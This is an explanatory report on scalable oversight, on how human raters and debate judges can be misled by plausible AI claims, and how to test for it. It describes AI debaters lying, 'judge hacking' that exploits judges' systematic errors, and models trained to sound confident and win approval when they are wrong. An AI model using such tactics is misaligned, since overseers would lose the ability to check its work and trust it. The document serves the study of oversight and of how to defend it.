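# Are human judges misled by plausible claims when they supervise AI?

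## How raters and debate judges supervise AI, and where an unchecked claim can win

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, rely partly on human judgments to train and check them. People rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two, and training makes the model produce more of what they approved. This works as far as people can tell good output from bad. When a model writes a proof or a program that its reader could not have written, the reader can approve wrong work or reject correct work. Researchers call the problem of rewarding such a model correctly *scalable oversight*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives an example in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, in which people score code without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run.

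People supervise AI as raters or judges. A rater scores or compares answers, usually to produce training data. A judge follows an argument between two AI systems and decides which is right. Some experiments use a weaker model as the judge, called a *model judge*. In either role, a person can accept a claim without checking it because it reads clearly or sounds right, and the AI is then rewarded for making it.

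### How a rating becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that get high scores from a system trained to predict human ratings. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes an early version for agents that act in an environment. A person compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and these comparisons replaced the reward that the environment would otherwise have supplied.

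With a language model the sequence runs as follows. The model writes two answers to the same question. A rater reads both and picks the better one. Engineers collect many such choices and fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number $r$. In the usual form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

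so only the gap between the two numbers matters. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model, in many small steps, towards answers with a high $r$, mostly on questions where no rater ever looks at the result.

An unchecked claim can win when a rater chooses between two answers. Suppose answer A is wrong but cites a precise figure and sounds knowledgeable, while answer B is correct but clumsily written. The raters have a few minutes each and look nothing up, and 70% of them choose A. The fitted score gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, in favour of A. Training pushes the model towards A as hard as if it were right, because the formula uses only the raters' choices and no later step checks whether the answer is true.

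Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on human feedback makes AI-written safety research appear correct to the people who judge it, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument, not a measurement, but it should hold wherever people's approval is a flawed guide to correctness. The model does not need to intend to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth beyond which answers people call best.

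Developers also let models do some of the rating. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, cites this shift as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep working as a corrective. Using model judges may not remove human errors, since a model trained on human ratings starts out with whatever errors those ratings contain.

### Debate, and its one-sided cousin

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems, which can be copies of the same one, debate each other before a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most useful true information. This verdict determines the reward, with one debater gaining what the other loses. In training, the system plays against itself repeatedly,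 as Go programs do. After training, it can give users its opening answer without running a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, Alice has nothing to add, and Bali wins. The attraction of the scheme is that the judge hears only one of the enormous number of lines of argument the two could have had. If both debaters are strong, Alice would have taken a better line had there been one, so a single short exchange is evidence about how the others would have gone.

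The weak point is Bob's claim that processing takes two weeks. Nobody looked it up, and the judge accepted it because Alice did not dispute it. She may have left it undisputed because it was true, because she didn't know it was false, or because she expected the judge to side with Bob whatever she replied. The stopping rule does not distinguish between these cases, because the debate ends when the debater who is behind no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

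How much a judge should infer from a debater's failure to refute an argument depends on the rules. Michael and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the original scheme let a judge treat that failure as reliable proof of the argument, and told the judge to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. They dropped the automatic penalty in their own debates, so a debater caught lying could still win. Because people's time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to decide most debates, much as a model predicts human ratings in RLHF.

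Researchers compare debate with *consultancy* to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. With no opponent to point out faults, a faulty claim stands unless the judge notices the problem. If Bob had been a consultant arguing for Bali, the passport might never have come up.

### The premise that lying is harder than refuting

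The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' 2018 claim that, in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who lies loses to one who exposes the lie, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Otherwise, the same training produces a system that is very good at convincing people of falsehoods. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

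Debate's theoretical support comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. The theory replaces the human judge with a fast procedure $H$ that never makes a mistake. If one debater offers an argument $x$ about a question $q$ and $H$ checks it, the game can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning whether some argument passes the check. These are the problems in the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with $y$, the game can settle $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning whether some argument passes whatever the opponent says. Further turns continue the alternation between $\exists$ and $\forall$. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

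Counting primes shows how a weak judge can catch a false claim it could not check directly. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, too many for any judge to count. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge, $H$, checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false too, and Bob points to it. They split that half in the same way and repeat until they reach a single number, which takes about thirty splits for a range of a billion. $H$ then only has to test whether that number is prime.

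The proof assumes that $H$ gets the last test right. When $H$ is a person, that test may be whether one sentence follows from another or whether a quotation is relevant, and the theorem doesn't help if the person tends to err in a predictable direction. How hard a lie is to refute therefore depends on the judge as well as on the game. If the judge already believes a false statement, the liar doesn't have to argue for it, and the honest debater may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues raise this worry and leave it to experiment.

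The main experiment in "AI safety via debate" tested a flawed judge against an optimised liar, with no human participants. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the two players revealed in turn. Researchers call this an information gap, because the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Part of that gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Without the commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

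With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly haphazardly across the digits, but the liar's successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was especially easy. This was probably because the players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to the dark gap that rules out an 8. The liar's search had found this weakness in the judge. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*, and it worked here even though every revealed pixel was genuine.

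### A question for experiments on people

In 2019, Irving and Askell asked psychologists and other social scientists to help find out whether people are good enough judges, since this can't be settled mathematically. They described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust could still give unbiased verdicts, because an honest debater will point out the bias. But a judge who readily accepts misleading evidence, and resists hearing why it misleads, will reward the debater who supplies more of it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves on the judge above some threshold of ability and does harm below it, but they acknowledged that the threshold was only an intuition and might differ for every question.

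AI systems in 2019 could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so the proposal was to have people act as both debaters and the judge, with one debater told to lie. Such an experiment has to establish whether the *winning* strategy is honest. Wins by honest debaters are weaker evidence, because a trained model may be a better liar than human volunteers.

In one of their informal trials, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson whether two classes of problems are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and the several people who later read the transcript all picked the honest side. Two debates among colleagues can't show how often judges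 are misled, but the first shows that a competent person arguing for the truth can lose for a reason that has little to do with the argument.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, extend the case from debate to the whole of training. Human judgments enter when developers curate data, when models learn from preferences, when auditors test a finished system and when users oversee it at work. The paper calls the cognitive and social properties of those judgments "strikingly under-examined" and names five bottlenecks: people's judgments are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much output, they struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot reliably verify work beyond their expertise. Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 proposal, also co-wrote this paper, so someone who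 helped put the premise forward is among those who insist most firmly on testing it.

### Errors that more judges do not cure

The obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several, and a majority vote comes first in the list of remedies that Irving and colleagues offer for judges who lean on their prior beliefs. Whether it helps depends on the kind of error. Take seven judges who decide independently, each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least four of them are, and the chance of that is

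$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{7-k} \approx 0.71.$$

If seven judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 such judges is right about 98% of the time. On a misleading question, where each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of seven is right about 29% of the time and the majority of 101 about 2%. Irving and Askell make the same point using Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result behind this arithmetic. Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members when each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when each is slightly more likely to be wrong.

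Averaging the verdicts of many judges cancels out their random errors. Adding more judges does not remove systematic errors, because the judges share and repeat them. A reward model trained on raters' judgments likewise smooths out their disagreements but learns the mistakes they have in common.

A judge's average accuracy can hide systematic errors. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and a judge is right on 65% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the misleading ones. The judge's overall accuracy is 60%, as in the first panel above. A majority vote of seven such judges would get about 80% of the ordinary questions right, but only 29% of the misleading ones. The share of misleading questions can also rise once a model is training against the verdicts, because the model gains by moving towards questions on which judges err. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*,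 a post from AISI, sets out this worry for debate. People might be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might still steer the judge towards those questions. Collecting more human answers to the same question helps with random errors, but the protocol has to find different questions to ask to deal with systematic ones.

### Lacking information and being misled

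A judge can also fail without being misled. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that both debaters saw and the judge did not. The judge can't check anything either debater says, so a sensible judge stays at 50% for lack of information. A misled judge comes to believe the wrong answer, often with some confidence, because they relied on how the claim was presented or on what they already thought instead of checking it.

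The difference affects the reward used in training. If raters cannot tell two answers apart and choose at random, they prefer each one half the time, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and the model gets no push in either direction. The raters who preferred the well-written wrong answer 70% of the time produced a gap of 0.85 in its favour, which trains the model to repeat their shared mistake. Irving and colleagues also considered ignorance the less harmful outcome, writing that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

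People who cannot check a claim are often misled by it, because they have little to go on except how it sounds. AISI notes that laypeople can judge a human expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness, and asks whether AI systems give off similar signals. Training for approval could make such signals unreliable, since a model can learn to sound crisp without having the expertise. Voudouris and colleagues list the two problems separately, as expertise-limited verification and biased judgement, and the remedies also differ. An uninformed judge may need only a source or an extra hour, while a misled judge may see no reason to open the source.

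A judge who is misled by a plausible claim is confident in a wrong verdict. Counting wrong verdicts is not enough to show that judges were misled, because a judge who guesses also gets many wrong. The experimenter also needs to know how sure the judge was, and whether the judge would have declined to answer if the rules had allowed it.

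## Designing a test that shows whether judges are misled

To find out whether plausible claims mislead judges, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judges do not. They show the judges an AI system's case for an answer, record what the judges believe before and after seeing it, and compare their verdicts with the correct answers. The hard part is ruling out other explanations for a wrong verdict, such as a difficult question or an inattentive judge.

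### Choosing questions and wrong answers

Every question needs a *gold label*, the correct answer, which experimenters hide from the judge and use to score the verdict. On hard questions, gold labels can be unreliable. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions to difficult problems and had experts check them. The experts passed only 222 of the 319 medical items as unambiguous and ready to use. If a mislabelled question stays in the test, a judge who answers it correctly is wrongly counted as misled.

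Wrong answers have to be plausible, and their style must not reveal that they are wrong. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, had a language model write wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems. They instructed it to prefer conceptual mistakes to addition errors, and to remove any quirk of style that would let a reader spot the wrong solution without following the reasoning. If such quirks remained, a judge could score well without checking the reasoning.

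### Creating a gap between judge and model

The AI system has to see or do something the judge cannot, because a judge who can check everything needs no help. One way to arrange this is to create an information gap, where the debaters read a passage and the judge doesn't. The judge lacks only information, and would understand the passage if shown it. A person supervising an advanced model will often have the opposite problem, such as being able to see a whole proof but not follow it.

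Tests that use a gap in expert knowledge more closely resemble supervision of an AI that is more capable than the judge. Laypeople judge arguments about medicine or law, and specialists supply the correct answers. But the gap between a layperson and a doctor may be a poor guide to the gap between a doctor and a system that is better than doctors. Specialists are also expensive, so these tests tend to be small.

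Using a weaker model as the judge costs far less than hiring people and yields thousands of verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a smaller Gemini model judge a larger one, to imitate a company using its previous model to supervise the next. They used gold labels to measure the results but not in the training they were studying, because a developer who had such labels would simply train on them. But a model judge's systematic errors may not match people's, so its results are evidence about people only if someone has compared model and human judges on the same material.

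Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created a gap in tools by giving a calculator to some of the arguing models but not to the judge. This is a mild handicap on school arithmetic, and it puts the judge in the position of a supervisor who knows exactly how to check a claim but lacks the equipment.

### Adding baselines

The same kind of judge should also answer the questions without reading an AI argument. If judges who read an argument get 55% right, the questions may just be hard. But if unaided judges get 60% right on the same questions, the argument probably made judges less accurate.

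This baseline is too easy to beat when there is an information gap, because an unaided judge who hasn't seen the passage can do little but guess. Researchers therefore add consultancy, usually making the lone AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, following an earlier paper by Kenton and others, object that this baseline is weak too, because beating it only shows that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear just the wrong side half the time.

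In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study with human evaluators, recommends considering it as a baseline. This baseline is much harder to beat, because current models mostly choose the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on more than 90% of a sample of arithmetic problems. A judge who always accepted its answer would therefore score above 90% on them without checking anything. Both versions are worth running, because open consultancy measures judges' accuracy when the AI behaves normally, and assigned consultancy shows what happens when it is wrong.

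A further control separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of having any explanation at all. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tests AI models as judges on questions about images, compares deliberately persuasive arguments with ordinary explanations and with no explanation. If ordinary explanations mislead judges as much as persuasive ones do, banning rhetorical tricks won't help.

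### Recording belief before and after

Judges should state a probability for each answer before and after they read the argument, because a verdict alone doesn't show how much the argument changed their beliefs. Suppose three judges give the same wrong verdict. The first went from 50% to 51% for the wrong answer, so the argument barely changed that judge's belief. The second went from 50% to 85%, so the argument misled them. The third was at 85% both before and after, so they were already wrong before they read the argument.

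*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same idea to yes-or-no decisions. It counts a person as accepting the AI's advice only if they had initially disagreed with it, because agreement from someone who already held that view doesn't show influence. When first decisions weren't recorded, it estimates acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. Comparing groups can also show whether asking for a first opinion affects the result. Stating an opinion may make people defend it, so experimenters can ask only half the judges for a starting belief and check whether the two halves' final beliefs differ.

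The form should also let judges say that they cannot tell. If judges who don't know are forced to choose, some will guess wrong, and those errors will look like the result of deception. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can distinguish AI teammates from human ones, offered "not sure" as an answer and did not convert those replies into guesses.

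Judges' written reasons help explain a test's results. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, recommend storing the ordered transcript, the evidence each side cited, the verdict, and the judge's reasons and expertise. An analyst can then check, for instance, whether judges who chose the wrong side were mostly repeating its opening speech.

### Turning verdicts into measures

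Suppose a judge accepts or rejects a series of answers, some correct and some wrong. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. The *hit rate*, $H$, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the *false positive rate*, $F$, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. When judges supply the reward in training, $F$ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward.

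The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the verdict and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who does no better than chance and −1 for one who is always wrong. If a share $b$ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share $a$ of all the answers,

$$\text{MCC} = (H - F)\,\sqrt{\frac{b\,(1-b)}{a\,(1-a)}}.$$

A judge can make more errors for two quite different reasons: they have become worse at telling true from false, or they have become readier to accept everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of how believable it is, and that the judge accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Correct answers tend to leave a stronger impression, but the two bell curves overlap. The measure *d′* ("d-prime")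 is the distance between the two curves, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on how language models decide when to act, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.8) = 0.84$ and $z(0.3) = -0.52$. A judge with a $d'$ of 0 cannot tell true claims from false ones. A judge with a positive $c$ is reluctant to accept claims, and one with a negative $c$ accepts them readily.

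In a hypothetical test, a judge first reads 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in plain wording. The judge then reads 200 comparable answers rewritten in the tone of a confident expert.

| | Plain wording | Expert tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 50% |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.44 |
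| $d'$ | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| $c$ | −0.16 | −0.64 |

The expert tone mainly made the judge more willing to accept answers. Accuracy and MCC both fall, but $d'$, which measures how well the judge tells true from false, has hardly moved, while $c$ is four times as far below zero. A judge with a lax threshold can improve by demanding more before accepting. If $d'$ had collapsed instead, a stricter judge would have rejected correct answers along with wrong ones, and only better information would have helped much.

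If the verdicts are independent, the change of 0.48 in $c$ has a 95% margin of error of about 0.28, so the threshold probably moved. The change of 0.09 in $d'$ has a margin of about 0.56, so two hundred answers per round are too few to show that discrimination stayed the same.

The result also depends on which answers get the expert tone. If the experimenter had rewritten only the wrong ones, the judge would still accept 80 correct answers but would now accept 50 wrong ones, and $d'$ would drop from 1.37 to 0.84. The tone would affect the judge exactly as before, but the effect would now look like a loss of discrimination because it raises the judge's acceptance of wrong answers only. A liar who sounds confident would benefit in the same way against an honest but hesitant opponent.

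### When the measures themselves mislead

Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of correct and wrong answers. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate, with a false positive rate of 100%. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly because such imbalances distort it less, but they still distort it. The judge in the second column of the table accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If that judge sees 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, accuracy rises from 70% to 86% and MCC falls from 0.44 to 0.35, although the judge's behavior hasn't changed. The mix changes during training as the model's answers get better or worse, so researchers should check a falling MCC against $H$ and $F$. $d'$ and $c$ do not depend on the mix.

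$d'$ is less reliable when acceptance rates are extreme. If a judge accepts every correct answer, the hit rate is 1 and $z(1)$ is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of hits and one to the total, so 100 hits out of 100 becomes $100.5/101$. Even with this correction, a few verdicts can change $d'$ substantially when the hit rate is near 1.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five model judges restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the recommending system had supposedly checked its work. The judges' accuracy was 80% with no account and 70% with the most elaborate one. The study attributes the whole fall to the criterion, which moved from −0.94 to −1.58, while $d'$ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. It counts a rejection as the positive response,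 so the lower criterion means that the models had become more willing to *reject*. The share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%.

The rise in false rejections is large, but the steadiness of $d'$ depends on about four cases. Each level of detail covered about 285 flawed recommendations, and the number that the models missed fell from about four (1.4%) to zero. After the usual correction, that drop adds roughly 0.77 to $d'$, which more than offsets the 0.53 that the extra false rejections subtract. Piloting the questions helps to avoid this problem, because researchers can drop those that unaided judges nearly always or almost never get right.

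None of these measures uses the judge's confidence. A judge is *calibrated* if about 80% of the claims they rate at 80% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. A common summary is the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the judge's probability that a claim is true and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A judge who gives 90% to a false claim gets a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for staying at 50%. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones, so experimenters should also report how confident judges were when they were wrong.

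Chen and colleagues compared models' confidence in wrong and right verdicts, and found sharp differences between models. Gemma 3 27B's confidence averaged 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it rightly accepted one. Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 94.4 and 94.9. A supervisor could catch some of Gemma's errors by sending its low-confidence verdicts to a second reviewer, but Qwen's confidence is almost no help in detecting the same mistake.

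### Putting the cue on both sides

In a debate between one right answer and one wrong one, a judge who accepts the wrong answer also rejects the right one, so the false positive rate is one minus accuracy. To test whether a presentation cue such as length or jargon sways the verdict, experimenters have to vary which side uses it.

Suppose the true side wins 60% of debates when neither side uses jargon, 69% when only the true side uses it, and 51% when only the false side does. Jargon then raises the win rate of whichever side uses it by nine percentage points. An experimenter who gives the jargon to each side equally often and reports average accuracy may conclude that it makes no difference, because the average is still 60%. An experimenter who gives it only to the true side will conclude that it helps judges find the truth.

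The solution is a crossed design: every question appears in both versions, and the analysis keeps track of where the cue was. Let $X$ be +1 when the true side has the cue, −1 when the false side has it and 0 when neither does. Then fit

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{true side wins})}{1 - P(\text{true side wins})} = \alpha + \beta X.$$

With the numbers above, $\alpha$, which describes how well judges do without the cue, is about 0.42, and $\beta$, which describes how far the cue pulls them, is about 0.38. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a signed variable of this kind for debates about detective stories. The order of speaking also needs to be coded as a signed variable, because otherwise an advantage from going first will look like an advantage from telling the truth.

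Everything else should stay fixed. Chen and colleagues ran five models three times on every combination of 19 tasks, correct and flawed recommendations, four levels of detail and two ways of labelling the evidence. The evidence within each task stayed the same, so any change in verdicts between versions had to come from how the system presented its case or from chance.

### Fixing the number of judges

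Experimenters should set the number of judges before they collect any data. If they keep adding judges until the result looks convincing, chance alone will eventually oblige. For two separate groups with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 69% against 51%, $n$ is about 112 per group, so the experiment needs about 224 judges with one verdict each. If the cue shifts verdicts half as much, to 64.5% and 55.5%, each group needs about 460 judges. Testing four cues separately, with 224 judges for each, takes about 900 judges. A null result from a few dozen people is therefore very weak evidence that a cue doesn't sway them.

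Asking each judge for more verdicts adds less information than it seems to. Suppose 112 judges in each group give ten verdicts apiece, and verdicts from the same judge correlate at 0.1. The 1,120 verdicts in a group then give about as much information as 590 independent ones. Collecting more verdicts on the same question also adds less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks, and they calculated their margins of error with the task as the unit, because a thousand more verdicts on one restaurant would provide no information about other recommendations.

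### Material that shows where the error is

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, perhaps because it was badly written. The verdict counts as correct, but the judge would have accepted the same error in better prose. To catch this, the test material has to record which answers are wrong and also where or what each error is.

*FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets of questions with long solutions, some of them flawed. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that few people can read. For most flawed solutions, experts have marked where the reasoning fails or described how it fails. Some errors are mistakes that models made on questions that were hard for them. In other cases, experts wrote the flawed solution, or a model planted an error and people reviewed it. Judges can be asked to say whether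 a solution is flawed and to identify the flaw.

Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on both tasks and found that success at one did not guarantee success at the other. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at saying whether a solution was flawed, but worse at finding the error. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and the human experts used as a baseline did so in 26%. The difficulty may come partly from the items themselves, since the experts often disagreed about what the fault was.

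The experts' annotations also help explain why a debate went wrong. If judges do worse as the questions get harder, the honest debater may have pointed to the real flaw but failed to make the judge understand it, or both debaters may have been making things up. Training rewards fabrication only in the second case. An experimenter can distinguish the two by comparing the debaters' criticisms with the annotations.

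To test supervision, experimenters can choose a model that does badly on one of the datasets as the judge and have it supervise a stronger but imperfect model. Llama 3.3 70B was often the weakest model in the 2025 comparison, so it would have suited the judge's role. Such rankings go out of date quickly, so anyone using the datasets now should measure the candidates again. Recchia and colleagues warn that planted errors may not resemble those of a model trained to deceive. They also used another model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which may have favoured certain styles of explanation.

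### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that for training purposes, judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A system that always trusted a mostly truthful AI would be very accurate, but it would pay the AI just as well for lying. They propose the *agent score difference* (ASD), which compares what the AI earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

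$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_{\top} - \ln p_{\bot}.$$

Computing the ASD requires running the protocol twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other it argues for the false answer, and $p_\bot$ is the probability that the judge gives to the false one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. If $p_\top$ is 0.8 and $p_\bot$ is 0.6, the ASD is $\ln(0.8/0.6)$, or about 0.29. The AI is then more convincing when it tells the truth, but the judge still favors the false answer when the AI argues for it. A judge who trusts the AI blindly believes it equally in both runs, so the ASD is zero.

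The benchmark also models how an AI might respond to this incentive. It assumes the AI argues for the truth with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\text{ASD}/\beta})$, where a smaller $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the regression) represents a stronger pursuit of reward. With an ASD of 0.29, the AI tells the truth 57% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. If the ASD were −0.29, the AI would lie about 95% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. The sign of the ASD therefore matters more as models get better at pursuing reward.

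In one demonstration, several models argued about 100 arithmetic questions before a single model judge, GPT-4o mini. The score was a variant of the Brier score, equal to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$, so it could not exceed 2.

| Protocol | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

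Debate performed best, but only modestly better than the unaided judge. The unaided judge assigned the true answer an average probability of about 0.81, compared with about 0.85 for the judge of a simultaneous debate. Consultancy did much worse than showing the judge one argument, which suggests that letting this judge question the AI gave the AI more chances to persuade it. Debate would have looked much more effective if it had been compared only with consultancy, the baseline that earlier studies used.

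Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and demonstrative, and the arithmetic was easy enough for the judge to do well alone. Adding more questions would not remove another limit of the method. The lying AI lies because it was instructed to, so the score compares an imitation of honesty with an imitation of dishonesty. A model that had learned in training which lies succeed might gain considerably more from lying.

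### Design faults that give the wrong answer

A test can fail if the judge knows more than the model or can see everything that matters, because it then measures only whether people can mark work they already understand. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by having their judge model solve the mathematics problems itself, and it got about 66% of them right. The model it was to supervise started slightly below that level and overtook it only after some training, so at first it lacked the advantage over the judge that they wanted. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the customer review that exposed each flaw was always on the screen. The models almost never missed a flaw, but the study doesn't show what happens when the evidence of a flaw is hard to find.

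Selecting the material in advance can inflate an effect. Suppose a cue changes the verdict in one debate out of ten, and the experimenter tests it on model judges and keeps only the debates where it worked. Human judges may then show a strong effect that would be rare in ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues screened their detective debates in roughly this way. Such screening is reasonable for learning whether a determined debater *could* sway people, but it cannot show how often people are swayed.

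Time limits make it hard to tell whether a judge was misled or rushed. A rater with five minutes may accept an error that the same rater would have found in an hour, in which case the remedy is more time. But judges can also use extra time to find support for what they already believed. *Confirmation bias* therefore recommends testing whether more time helps or hurts on questions where the judge starts out wrong. An experimenter can randomly assign judges to short or long sessions and compare their false positive rates on those questions alone.

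Average scores are a poor guide when rare failures are the main danger. If judges make no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen questions, their true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. When an AI system writes thousands of programs a day, one bad program that judges approve can be enough to cause harm, and training may push a model towards the questions where judges fail. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest reporting the worst score differences alongside the average. Experimenters can also pay people to construct debates that fool the judges, then try those debates on new judges to see which failures repeat.

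## Testing raters in human feedback

RLHF will produce a misleading model if raters approve some kinds of wrong answer too readily and the process then trains the model to give more of those answers. Two studies from 2023 tested raters on answers that models had already written. In 2024, researchers trained models on simulated human approval and measured whether people became worse at judging the models' answers. Critics have since found serious faults in that experiment.

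### Errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative, as if they knew the subject well, or cautious, as if they did not. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. Because the tone might change how many errors an answer actually contained, the researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

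| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, by crowdworkers' count | Factual errors, by the researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers, which contained the fewest. For answers written with no instruction about tone, the error rate they reported was about a fifth of the researchers', and for authoritative answers it was less than a tenth. The 300 checked answers covered five conditions, including simple and complex wording, so each figure in the last column is based on about 60 answers at most. That is enough to show that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both ordinary and authoritative answers, but too few to say that the authoritative ones contained more errors.

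The crowdworkers could have looked the facts up, and were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in both answers.

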